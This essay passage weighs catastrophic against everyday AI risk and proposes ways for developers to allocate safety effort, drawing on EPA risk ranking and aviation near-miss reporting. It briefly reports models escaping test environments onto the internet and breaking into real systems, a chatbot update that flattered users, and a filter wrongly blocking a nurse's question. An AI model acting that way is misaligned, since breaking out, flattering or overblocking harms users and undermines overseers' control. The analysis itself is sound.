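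*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that harms from existing systems can worsen other dangers to humanity. For example, if widespread false information made people respond so badly to emergencies that the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, the expected harm from false information would rise by $200 million a year. Nobody knows whether the effect is larger than this or close to zero, and the paper calls for estimates of how likely its mechanisms are.

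In the accumulative argument, everyday harm still matters partly because it could lead to something bigger. Silva and Oduro object to ranking harms this way. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person as if he stood for all of humanity. They say that the scope of AI safety determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". One of their examples is a health algorithm, already in use, that referred too few Black patients for extra care. They contrast such cases with the physicist Max Tegmark's remark that once humans are extinct, all the other issues "cease to even matter".

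Tegmark's remark is true but doesn't settle how to divide a budget, because extinction is only a possibility and the patients were already missing out on care. Silva and Oduro are also right that somebody has to choose the thresholds, and developers mostly write their frameworks without consulting the people affected.

Their argument about the field's origins is weaker. They cite work that traces much of the AI safety movement's thinking to eugenics. That may help explain what the movement overlooks, but a risk can be real whatever the history of the people who warn about it. An engineered pandemic would also kill Black people, possibly at higher rates if they had worse access to care. So their case better supports adding harms to the list than removing any.

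### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. Serazio (2026) points out in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Another suspicion is that companies want rules so strict that only a few large firms could meet them.

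In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all three stories clearly false. He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. A 2024 follow-up to the researcher survey covered 1,580 people, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. Of the three scientists known as the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger and Yoshua Bengio turned to activism, while Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried.

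Alexander also describes employees who quit over the danger. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Second, he argues that company leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was debating the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

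This is good evidence that the worry is sincere, but sincerity doesn't rule out self-interest. Serazio's point holds even if every executive believes the warnings, because customers may still hear them as advertising. An early belief can also be wrong. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely both to fear it and to start a company that builds it, so we would expect to find worried founders whether or not they were right.

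Employees' requests are similarly ambiguous. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed that July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories say that no company dares to slow down alone, which is what standard economics predicts for a safety measure whose benefits go mostly to others, though a cynic could say that a slowdown for everyone protects the companies in the lead. The results of a company's safety work are a better guide to whether its emphasis is a mistake than guesses about its motives.

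### Does one concern displace the other?

Lennard's charge of distraction depends on a causal claim that can be tested. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The samples were balanced by ideology and gender.

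The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines and their opening text about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

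Reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
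| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, is statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi correct for testing many hypotheses. The −0.42 is the only sign of distraction, but it just missed the usual threshold for significance and didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

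The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make the public stop caring about bias, but they provide little evidence about how a company divides its budget. A participant can rate both kinds of risk a 9, while a company that spends more of its budget on one has less left for the other. The participants also answered after one short exposure, whereas a company's priorities become fixed over years in job descriptions, release tests and meeting agendas. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

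*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps, each of which could be wrong. For example, some critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distracts from present harms. But the launch of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment needn't mean less work on present harms. The paper adds that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

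The growth of safety research isn't proof that it displaced ethics research either. At the conferences Silva and Oduro studied, safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, but the total number of papers had nearly tripled since 2020, from 6,946 to 20,160, leaving room for safety research to grow without displacing ethics research.

For a company, the effect of putting more effort into catastrophic risk depends on where that effort comes from. Suppose an engineer prevents $1 million of expected harm a year by working on catastrophic risk and $2 million by working on everyday failures. If every engineer added to catastrophic risk comes from work on everyday failures, each transfer increases expected harm by $1 million a year. If only one in four does, and the rest come from building new features, each transfer reduces expected harm by an average of $500,000 a year. Anthropic's transfer of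 product engineers to security and related work in 2026 mostly reduced work on new features, so at least one large shift in effort didn't obviously take people away from everyday safety.

### What should "AI safety" include?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think part of the problem is how researchers use the term "AI safety". They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many researchers would say they already accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that in practice these researchers often reserve the term for work on catastrophes caused by future systems and treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

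Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition of "AI safety" would serve people best, rather than which one people use now. The boundaries of a field affect who reads whose work, what funders pay for and which experts politicians invite. If "AI safety" means only preventing catastrophe, a government that consults AI safety experts may never hear from anyone who studies discrimination. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore want researchers who study catastrophic risks and those who study harms such as discrimination to work together more closely and both take part in political debate.

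This is a good argument about who should be involved, but a broad definition of safety can hide neglect of a particular kind of harm. At the Texas City refinery, a good record on one kind of safety obscured a bad record on another. An AI developer that reported a single safety budget could likewise spend it on content filters that customers wanted anyway. It may be best to define safety broadly but report spending on each kind of harm separately.

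### Work that serves both ends

Some safety work reduces both kinds of risk. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single model can spread false information, assist a cyberattack and speed up weapons development, so safeguards on the model can reduce many risks at once. Interpretability is another example. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention that researchers who worry about deceptive models and those who worry about discrimination may both need to know how a model reached its answer, because the model's outputs alone can mislead them.

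Monitoring and incident response also help with both everyday and catastrophic risks. Whether a model is flattering distressed users or attacking another company's servers, the developer needs logs, someone on duty to read the alerts, the authority to act and a way to stop the model or restore an older one. Developers can undervalue this work if they budget for the two kinds of risk separately. Suppose a monitoring system costs $10 million and would prevent $6 million of everyday harm and $6 million of expected catastrophic harm. Two teams that each counted only their own benefit would both reject it, even though the combined benefit exceeds the cost.

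The overlap has limits, since a monitor for stolen passwords won't detect a wrong voting deadline. A specialist in viruses can't easily replace a clinician who designs tests for conversations about suicide, but their work competes for money, for the engineers who retrain the model after a bad result, and for time before a release. Sometimes one kind of protection directly harms the other's goals, as when a filter against biological weapons blocks a nurse's question about an infection.

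### Facts, values and the effect of effort

Two people can have different reasons for disagreeing about whether to emphasize catastrophe. Suppose a developer can pay for only one of two programs. The first would save 1,000 lives by preventing everyday failures, such as bad medical advice. The second would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk that AI causes human extinction. About 8 billion people are alive today.

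Someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' median of 5% expects the second program to save 40,000 lives. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% expects it to save 80 and prefers the first. The two programs would be equal at a risk of 0.125%. This disagreement is factual, and better evidence about how models behave and how fast their abilities grow could narrow it. Disputes about how quickly society adopts AI, and whether work on catastrophic risks takes staff from work on everyday ones, are also factual.

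Suppose the skeptic also counts 100 billion people who would be born if humanity survives. At the same 0.01%, the second program saves 1,080 lives, slightly more than the first. She can't determine by experiment whether to count those people, how much extra weight to give to harm that falls on people already disadvantaged, as Silva and Oduro would, or whether to prefer a nearly certain benefit to a small chance of an enormous one.

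The remaining disagreement is about how much the work reduces the risk. Even at a 5% risk, the second program is worse than the first if it removes less than 1/400,000 of that risk. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed expected practical safeguards to cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities almost in half. They also expected the risks that started out highest to fall the most in absolute terms, which would favor working on those. But the survey's scenario didn't specify the safeguards or their cost, and Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with higher starting estimates had more room to fall.

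A developer can reasonably put strong emphasis on catastrophic risk if it thinks the risk is more than tiny and has work that would measurably reduce it. The emphasis becomes a mistake if the developer keeps expanding that work after it stops reducing the risk, when the same engineers could be making easy fixes to everyday failures.

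## What helps an organization correct the balance?

An organization has to compare its work on different risks to notice when work on one of them has stopped being worthwhile. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely did this in the mid-1980s. In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, Morgenstern (1987) described budget debates about small increases and cuts, in which nobody examined the much larger base programs. Morgenstern ran the agency's policy analysis office and helped organize its first attempt to fix this.

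### Ranking risks side by side

In 1986, EPA's administrator asked roughly 75 of the agency's managers and experts to compare the environmental problems it might work on. They published the results in *Unfinished Business* (1987).

Four groups spent about nine months ranking 31 environmental problems, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned waste sites. Each group covered one type of risk: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, or "welfare" effects such as haze and damaged materials. They ranked the risk that remained under existing controls and didn't try to add the four types together. No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four.

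The table compares some of their findings with national polls from the time. The polls used somewhat different categories, so the match is rough.

| Problem | Risk, according to EPA's experts | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution, including radon | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
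| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | Relatively high | Low | High |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

EPA's effort followed public opinion more closely than expert opinion. Most of the table fits the usual criticism that vivid risks get more attention than everyday ones. Waste sites had frightened people since Love Canal, while radon is an invisible gas in ordinary basements. But EPA also did little about chemical accidents, in the fourth row, even though they worried both the public and the experts.

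A mismatch between risk and effort isn't always a mistake. Morgenstern pointed out that water pollution from factories and cities ranked low as a health risk partly because the EPA had worked so hard on it. That explanation doesn't apply to waste sites, where the risks looked low even without much past effort.

A bigger gap in the exercise was that the experts left out how hard each risk would be to reduce, partly because omitting this made the project less threatening to the people taking part. Without that information, nobody could apply the marginal rule. Morgenstern suspected that money should shift toward neglected areas anyway, because the first steps there, such as research and public education, are usually cheap for what they achieve. His guess is sensible, but he conceded that EPA hadn't done the analysis to support it.

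The data were also limited. EPA had reasonable figures for about 30 hazardous air pollutants, which together posed a moderately high risk, but almost nothing on hundreds of others. The experts had to judge whether the others could add much more risk or whether EPA had studied the 30 first because they were the worst.

Some things did change. A panel of outside scientists reviewed the ranking in 1990 and reached much the same conclusion, although it declined to rank risks to human health. For its 1991 budget, EPA analyzed how much risk reduction each proposed change would gain or lose, according to GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991). McGartland (2000), an EPA official, told the Senate that the agency also spent about $1 million a year during the 1990s helping states, cities and tribes make their own rankings. *Comparative Risk Projects* (Konisky, 1999) analyzed 39 finished rankings of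 health risks.

The large sums were much harder to move. In 1991, GAO cited an EPA projection that yearly costs related to Superfund, the program for abandoned waste sites, would grow from $683 million in 1987 to over $8 billion by 2000. Congress had written the cleanup into law, and EPA could shift only $1 million at a time between programs without formal approval. McGartland said EPA would probably never set priorities by risk ranking alone, because it also had to consider the law, costs, fairness and what communities wanted.

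A ranking can also become a political weapon, as the EPA report later did for people who wanted a cost-benefit test for every environmental protection. An AI developer that published such a list might fear that people who doubt the lowest-ranked risk would use it the same way.

Still, a developer could use this remedy more easily than EPA could, because no legislature writes a developer's budget. The developer could start with the 24 AI risks that Saeri and colleagues' expert panel rated. It would then need to add a second column showing the staff, money and computing power it gives to each risk.

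### Learning from near misses

Experts have to guess less if somebody records how often things almost go wrong, but people tend to treat a near miss as good news. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but significantly differently after a failure, even though only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

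In further experiments, people who had information about near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the situation felt safer to the first group, even though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds. If that's right, giving managers better statistics won't be enough.

The companies that a hurricane had narrowly missed did the opposite, at least the first time, and hoarded cash. The difference may come from how people interpret a near miss. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people underestimate the danger if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. That is much harder to do when the next county is in ruins than when a mission comes home safely with no damage to see.

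Near misses are valuable because they are far more common than disasters. Suppose one in every 1,000 close calls between aircraft ends in a collision. An airport with 10 close calls a year has a 1% yearly chance of a collision, and one with 40 has a 4% chance. There is a 61% chance that neither will have a collision in ten years, so managers who count only collisions would probably think the two airports equally safe, when counting close calls could show the difference within a year.

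The aviation industry learned from a crash that airlines needed to share reports of near misses. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but airlines had no system for passing such reports to one another, according to NASA (2021).

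The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 to fill that gap. Anyone can report a safety problem, including pilots, controllers and mechanics. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes names from the reports. Under a rule quoted by NASA (2016), the FAA will not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents and crimes.

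People evidently trust NASA's aviation safety reporting system. NASA received more than 106,000 reports in 2023 and says nobody has ever breached a reporter's confidentiality. But the number of reports doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented, and it is a poor measure of how often a problem occurs because it depends on who chooses to report. NASA (2017) describes the system's purpose more modestly, as detecting safety issues from sometimes weak signals.

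Even strong signals don't help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan airport in Washington. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found thousands of earlier cases in which helicopters and airliners had come too close there, according to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). After a near miss at the same spot in 2013, a working group recommended that the FAA move or remove the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither.

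The NTSB's summary, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, adds that local controllers had also warned the FAA, and that the Army had no program for monitoring flight data from its helicopters near major airports. The FAA had the data, the warnings and a proposed fix. Besides collecting reports, a reporting system therefore needs to require a named person to accept or reject each recommendation by a set date and give a reason.

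### Official skeptics and evaluation afterward

Near-miss reports mostly reveal dangers that an organization has underrated. Quiggin worried about the opposite error, because he thought most of the money spent on the year 2000 computer bug was wasted. In his view, doubters risked personal blame, while the savings would have gone to everyone else.

Quiggin suggests giving someone the job of raising doubts, like the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", an official who collected the evidence against each candidate for sainthood. He notes that Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and created more saints than all his predecessors since the 16th century combined, which suggests to Quiggin that the office had been a real obstacle. This evidence isn't strong. The pope might have abolished the office and approved more candidates because he wanted more saints, and a larger number of saints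 doesn't mean that the extra ones were undeserving.

Quiggin also wants organizations to evaluate prevention programs after they end. He thinks this is especially necessary for prevention because nobody has much interest in asking whether a program that everyone supported was worth the cost.

Quiggin doesn't test either proposal on a safety budget. He thinks they probably wouldn't have prevented excessive spending on the bug, though they might have reduced it and moved more of the money into general disaster preparedness. Appointing a skeptic can easily become a formality, because colleagues know that objecting is part of the job and discount the objections. A skeptic who challenged only spending would have made things worse at BP's Texas City refinery, where somebody needed to question the encouraging injury figures.

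### Rules that AI developers already follow

Three related measures were in force at AI developers by late 2026. The first was OpenAI's rule that behavioral problems such as invented facts, deception and unreliability could block a release. The company stated this after withdrawing the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It added that testers' impressions could be enough to block a release, even when users liked the product.

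The rule lets some everyday failures block a launch, much as weapons risks already could. It addresses the actual mistake, which was letting good ratings override testers' doubts. Outsiders can't easily check whether the rule works, because a canceled launch leaves no public trace unless the company announces it. The rule also works best for problems that someone has thought to look for.

OpenAI's safety cases are meant to address that weakness by making a team write down each assumption it relies on. In November 2026, OpenAI described using them along with a required review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. But a written assumption can still be wrong, as OpenAI learned in September when a model in training reached the internet. A safety case helps most if a reviewer who doesn't depend on the project's success tries to find flaws in it, a role close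 to the one Quiggin had in mind.

The third measure is a legal duty to report incidents. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union also requires developers of such models to report serious incidents.

These duties serve roughly the same purpose for catastrophes as accident reporting does in aviation. They help less with everyday harm, because California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. A chatbot giving thousands of voters the wrong deadline wouldn't qualify. Many near misses may not qualify either, and a company that fears penalties has a reason to read the definition narrowly.

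### Proposals that nobody has put into general practice

A shared system for reporting near misses could help AI developers find problems sooner. In 2026, Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and then found that its own models had been breaking into real systems since January. If developers had been sharing confidential reports, somebody might have noticed the misconfigured test environments months earlier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) had already published a proposal to handle AI near misses the way aviation does.

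Copying the system wouldn't be simple. AI has no obvious equivalent of NASA, a trusted outsider with no airline of its own. Pilots at competing airlines fly similar aircraft by the same rules, while a detailed report of an AI failure could reveal a trade secret or show someone how to carry out an attack. A narrower version might cover only test environments and monitoring, where developers can learn the most from one another with the least need for secrecy.

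Outside researchers need a different kind of access to study everyday harms. At present, they rely mostly on incident databases, old or heavily summarized chat records, and their own tests of public models. Strauss and colleagues propose giving them structured access to data from AI systems in use, including logs of what the systems did, business metrics and the data used to adjust the models. Companies already collect this data to manage quality, and Strauss and colleagues argue that standard monitoring tools make it increasingly practical to share.

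They see liability as the main obstacle, because a company that opens its logs may be giving evidence to the people suing it. They suggest "safe harbors", legal protections for companies that share their logs. But these protections could weaken lawsuits, which are one of the few things that make companies pay for everyday harm. A safe harbor could reduce this problem by protecting only the act of sharing and leaving companies liable for the harm itself.

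Privacy is another problem, particularly for the conversations researchers could learn the most from, such as those with users in distress. Logs also end when the conversation does, so researchers can see that a chatbot gave bad medical advice, but usually not whether the person followed it.

### An allocation review for a developer

A company can compare its own risks without waiting for any of these proposals. For example, a developer with ten extra safety engineers for a year could reserve two for risks that nobody can measure yet and use a short review to decide where the other eight work.

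The first step is to list the risks and at least two ways of reducing each. Berger and colleagues show why alternatives matter with the example of Napa, California, a town that had rejected the Army Corps of Engineers' conventional plans for controlling floods. A local coalition then proposed an option the Corps hadn't considered, which was to remove levees and restore more than 650 acres of wetland to absorb the water, and this worked.

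Next, the organization gives each risk an owner with the authority to fix it. The owner estimates how much expected harm the first additional engineer would prevent, then the second, and so on. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Risk | Owner | First engineer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test environments that leak onto the internet | Head of testing | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
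| Wrong answers about deadlines and rules | Head of product quality | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Harmful replies to users in distress | Head of model behavior | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Help with biological weapons | Head of misuse prevention | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The developer assigns engineers one at a time, each to the area where they would prevent the most harm. Weapons get three of the eight engineers, test environments and distressed users get two each, and wrong answers get one. Weapons come last in the first column but get the most engineers because the benefit of adding each one falls slowly.

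The weapons row is also the least certain. Suppose each additional engineer working on weapons prevents 10% less than the one before. If the true risk is a fifth of the owner's estimate, none of the eight engineers should work on it, and if it is five times the estimate, all of them should. A manager who thinks the low, middle and high risk figures are equally likely should use their average, which is about twice the middle figure. Weapons would then get six engineers, and test environments and wrong answers would get one each.

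Distressed users would get none, so a lot depends on one person's guess. An official skeptic would be most useful here. The skeptic should ask the head of misuse prevention what evidence would cut the estimate to a fifth, and ask the other owners what evidence would show that theirs are five times too low.

The two reserved engineers need a different rule, because the calculation can't handle a risk without numbers. One might study whether people lose skills by relying on the model, and the other whether a model could hide its aims from its developer. Their first task is to find something to measure. If they succeed, the risk goes into the table the next year. If they have made no progress after two or three years, someone else should get the place to study another risk. No formula gives the right size for the reserve, but without a reserve the review would favor the risks that are easiest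 to count. The time limit is needed because the reserve could otherwise end up funding work on whichever risks frighten the leadership.

A review that assigns only new staff would repeat the mistake Morgenstern saw at EPA. Once a year, each owner should also estimate how much more harm would occur if the team lost one engineer. If the tenth person on one risk prevents less harm than the first person would on another, the developer can improve its safety by moving that person, without hiring anyone.

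### The same review for a deployer

A deployer's version is shorter, and most of the numbers are easier to find. Suppose a travel company uses one AI system to answer customers and another to screen job applicants. It has $60,000 a year for reducing AI risks and reserves $15,000 for something it can't measure. The figures are again invented, and the losses include customers' losses.

| Risk | Owner | Next step | Yearly cost | Yearly loss prevented |
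|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder uses a stolen chatbot administrator login | Head of IT | Require a second login step | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| The chatbot misstates the refund policy | Head of customer service | Test it monthly with standard questions | $6,000 | $20,000 |
| Staff send out AI-written documents with false references | Head of legal | Check every reference | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| The chatbot makes other mistakes | Head of customer service | Have an employee read every answer | $200,000 | $30,000 |
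| The hiring system scores one group too low | Head of personnel | Pay for an outside audit | $15,000 | Unknown |

The company should take the first three steps, which cost $41,000 and prevent $95,000 in losses. It should reject the fourth and spend the reserve on the audit. It can keep the remaining $4,000 until someone finds another worthwhile repair.

The company would cancel the refund test if it counted only its own losses. If customers bear $15,000 of the $20,000 loss, the test costs the company $6,000 and saves it only $5,000. Recording the company's and customers' losses separately at least means that a manager who cancels the test knows how much customers could lose.

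Biological weapons aren't on the list because the company can't retrain the model. But the company can ask the developer, in one email, what safeguards remain when the model runs inside another company's product.

A year later, the head of customer service can compare the predicted savings with the actual refunds and complaints. If the test found no errors, she should ask whether the chatbot has improved or the test questions are out of date. Deliberately adding a few wrong answers to the results would show whether the person checking them is still paying attention.
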